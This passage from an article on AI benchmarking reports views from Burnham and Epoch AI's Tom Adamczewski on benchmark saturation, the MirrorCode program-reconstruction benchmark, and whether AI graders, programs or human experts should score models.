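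Burnham is optimistic and calls the present almost "a golden age of benchmarking", because benchmarks have so much more to measure. A benchmark that models master the day it is released is still informative, since it shows that they can do those tasks. Burnham advises claiming only that a model can do tasks like the ones in the benchmark, and choosing tasks that matter in themselves.

Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, agrees that they will survive but doubts that this advice is easy to follow, because nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. In 2020, he would have expected an AI that could answer half of GPQA's questions to affect society far more than it did. He suspects that long, real tasks contain something inherently hard to fit into a benchmark.

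One reason, Kapoor and colleagues suggest, is that a task specified precisely enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for a company to train on. Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, gives an AI a program's documentation and a working copy to run, but not its source code, and asks it to write a program that behaves identically. Adamczewski expected this to be very hard, but while the benchmark was still in development, models rebuilt a program whose original has about 16,000 lines of code, which Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer several weeks. The task defined exactly what the program should do and let the models check their progress, which is rarely true when building a new product.

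The two also differ over who should do the grading. Adamczewski would like researchers to work out how to use AI graders well. Burnham has more faith in a program that checks the answer or a person who reads it, and is unsure about the "tempting" middle ground of asking an AI. Burnham would rather repeat a difficult real task every few months and have experts look at the results, even if that might delay a new model's grade.

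Even then, short reasoning tests would be useful. When an agent fails at a six-day research project, the failure alone doesn't show whether it couldn't reason through the problem or stopped too early. A benchmark that isolates the reasoning can help distinguish the two in far less time than another six-day run.
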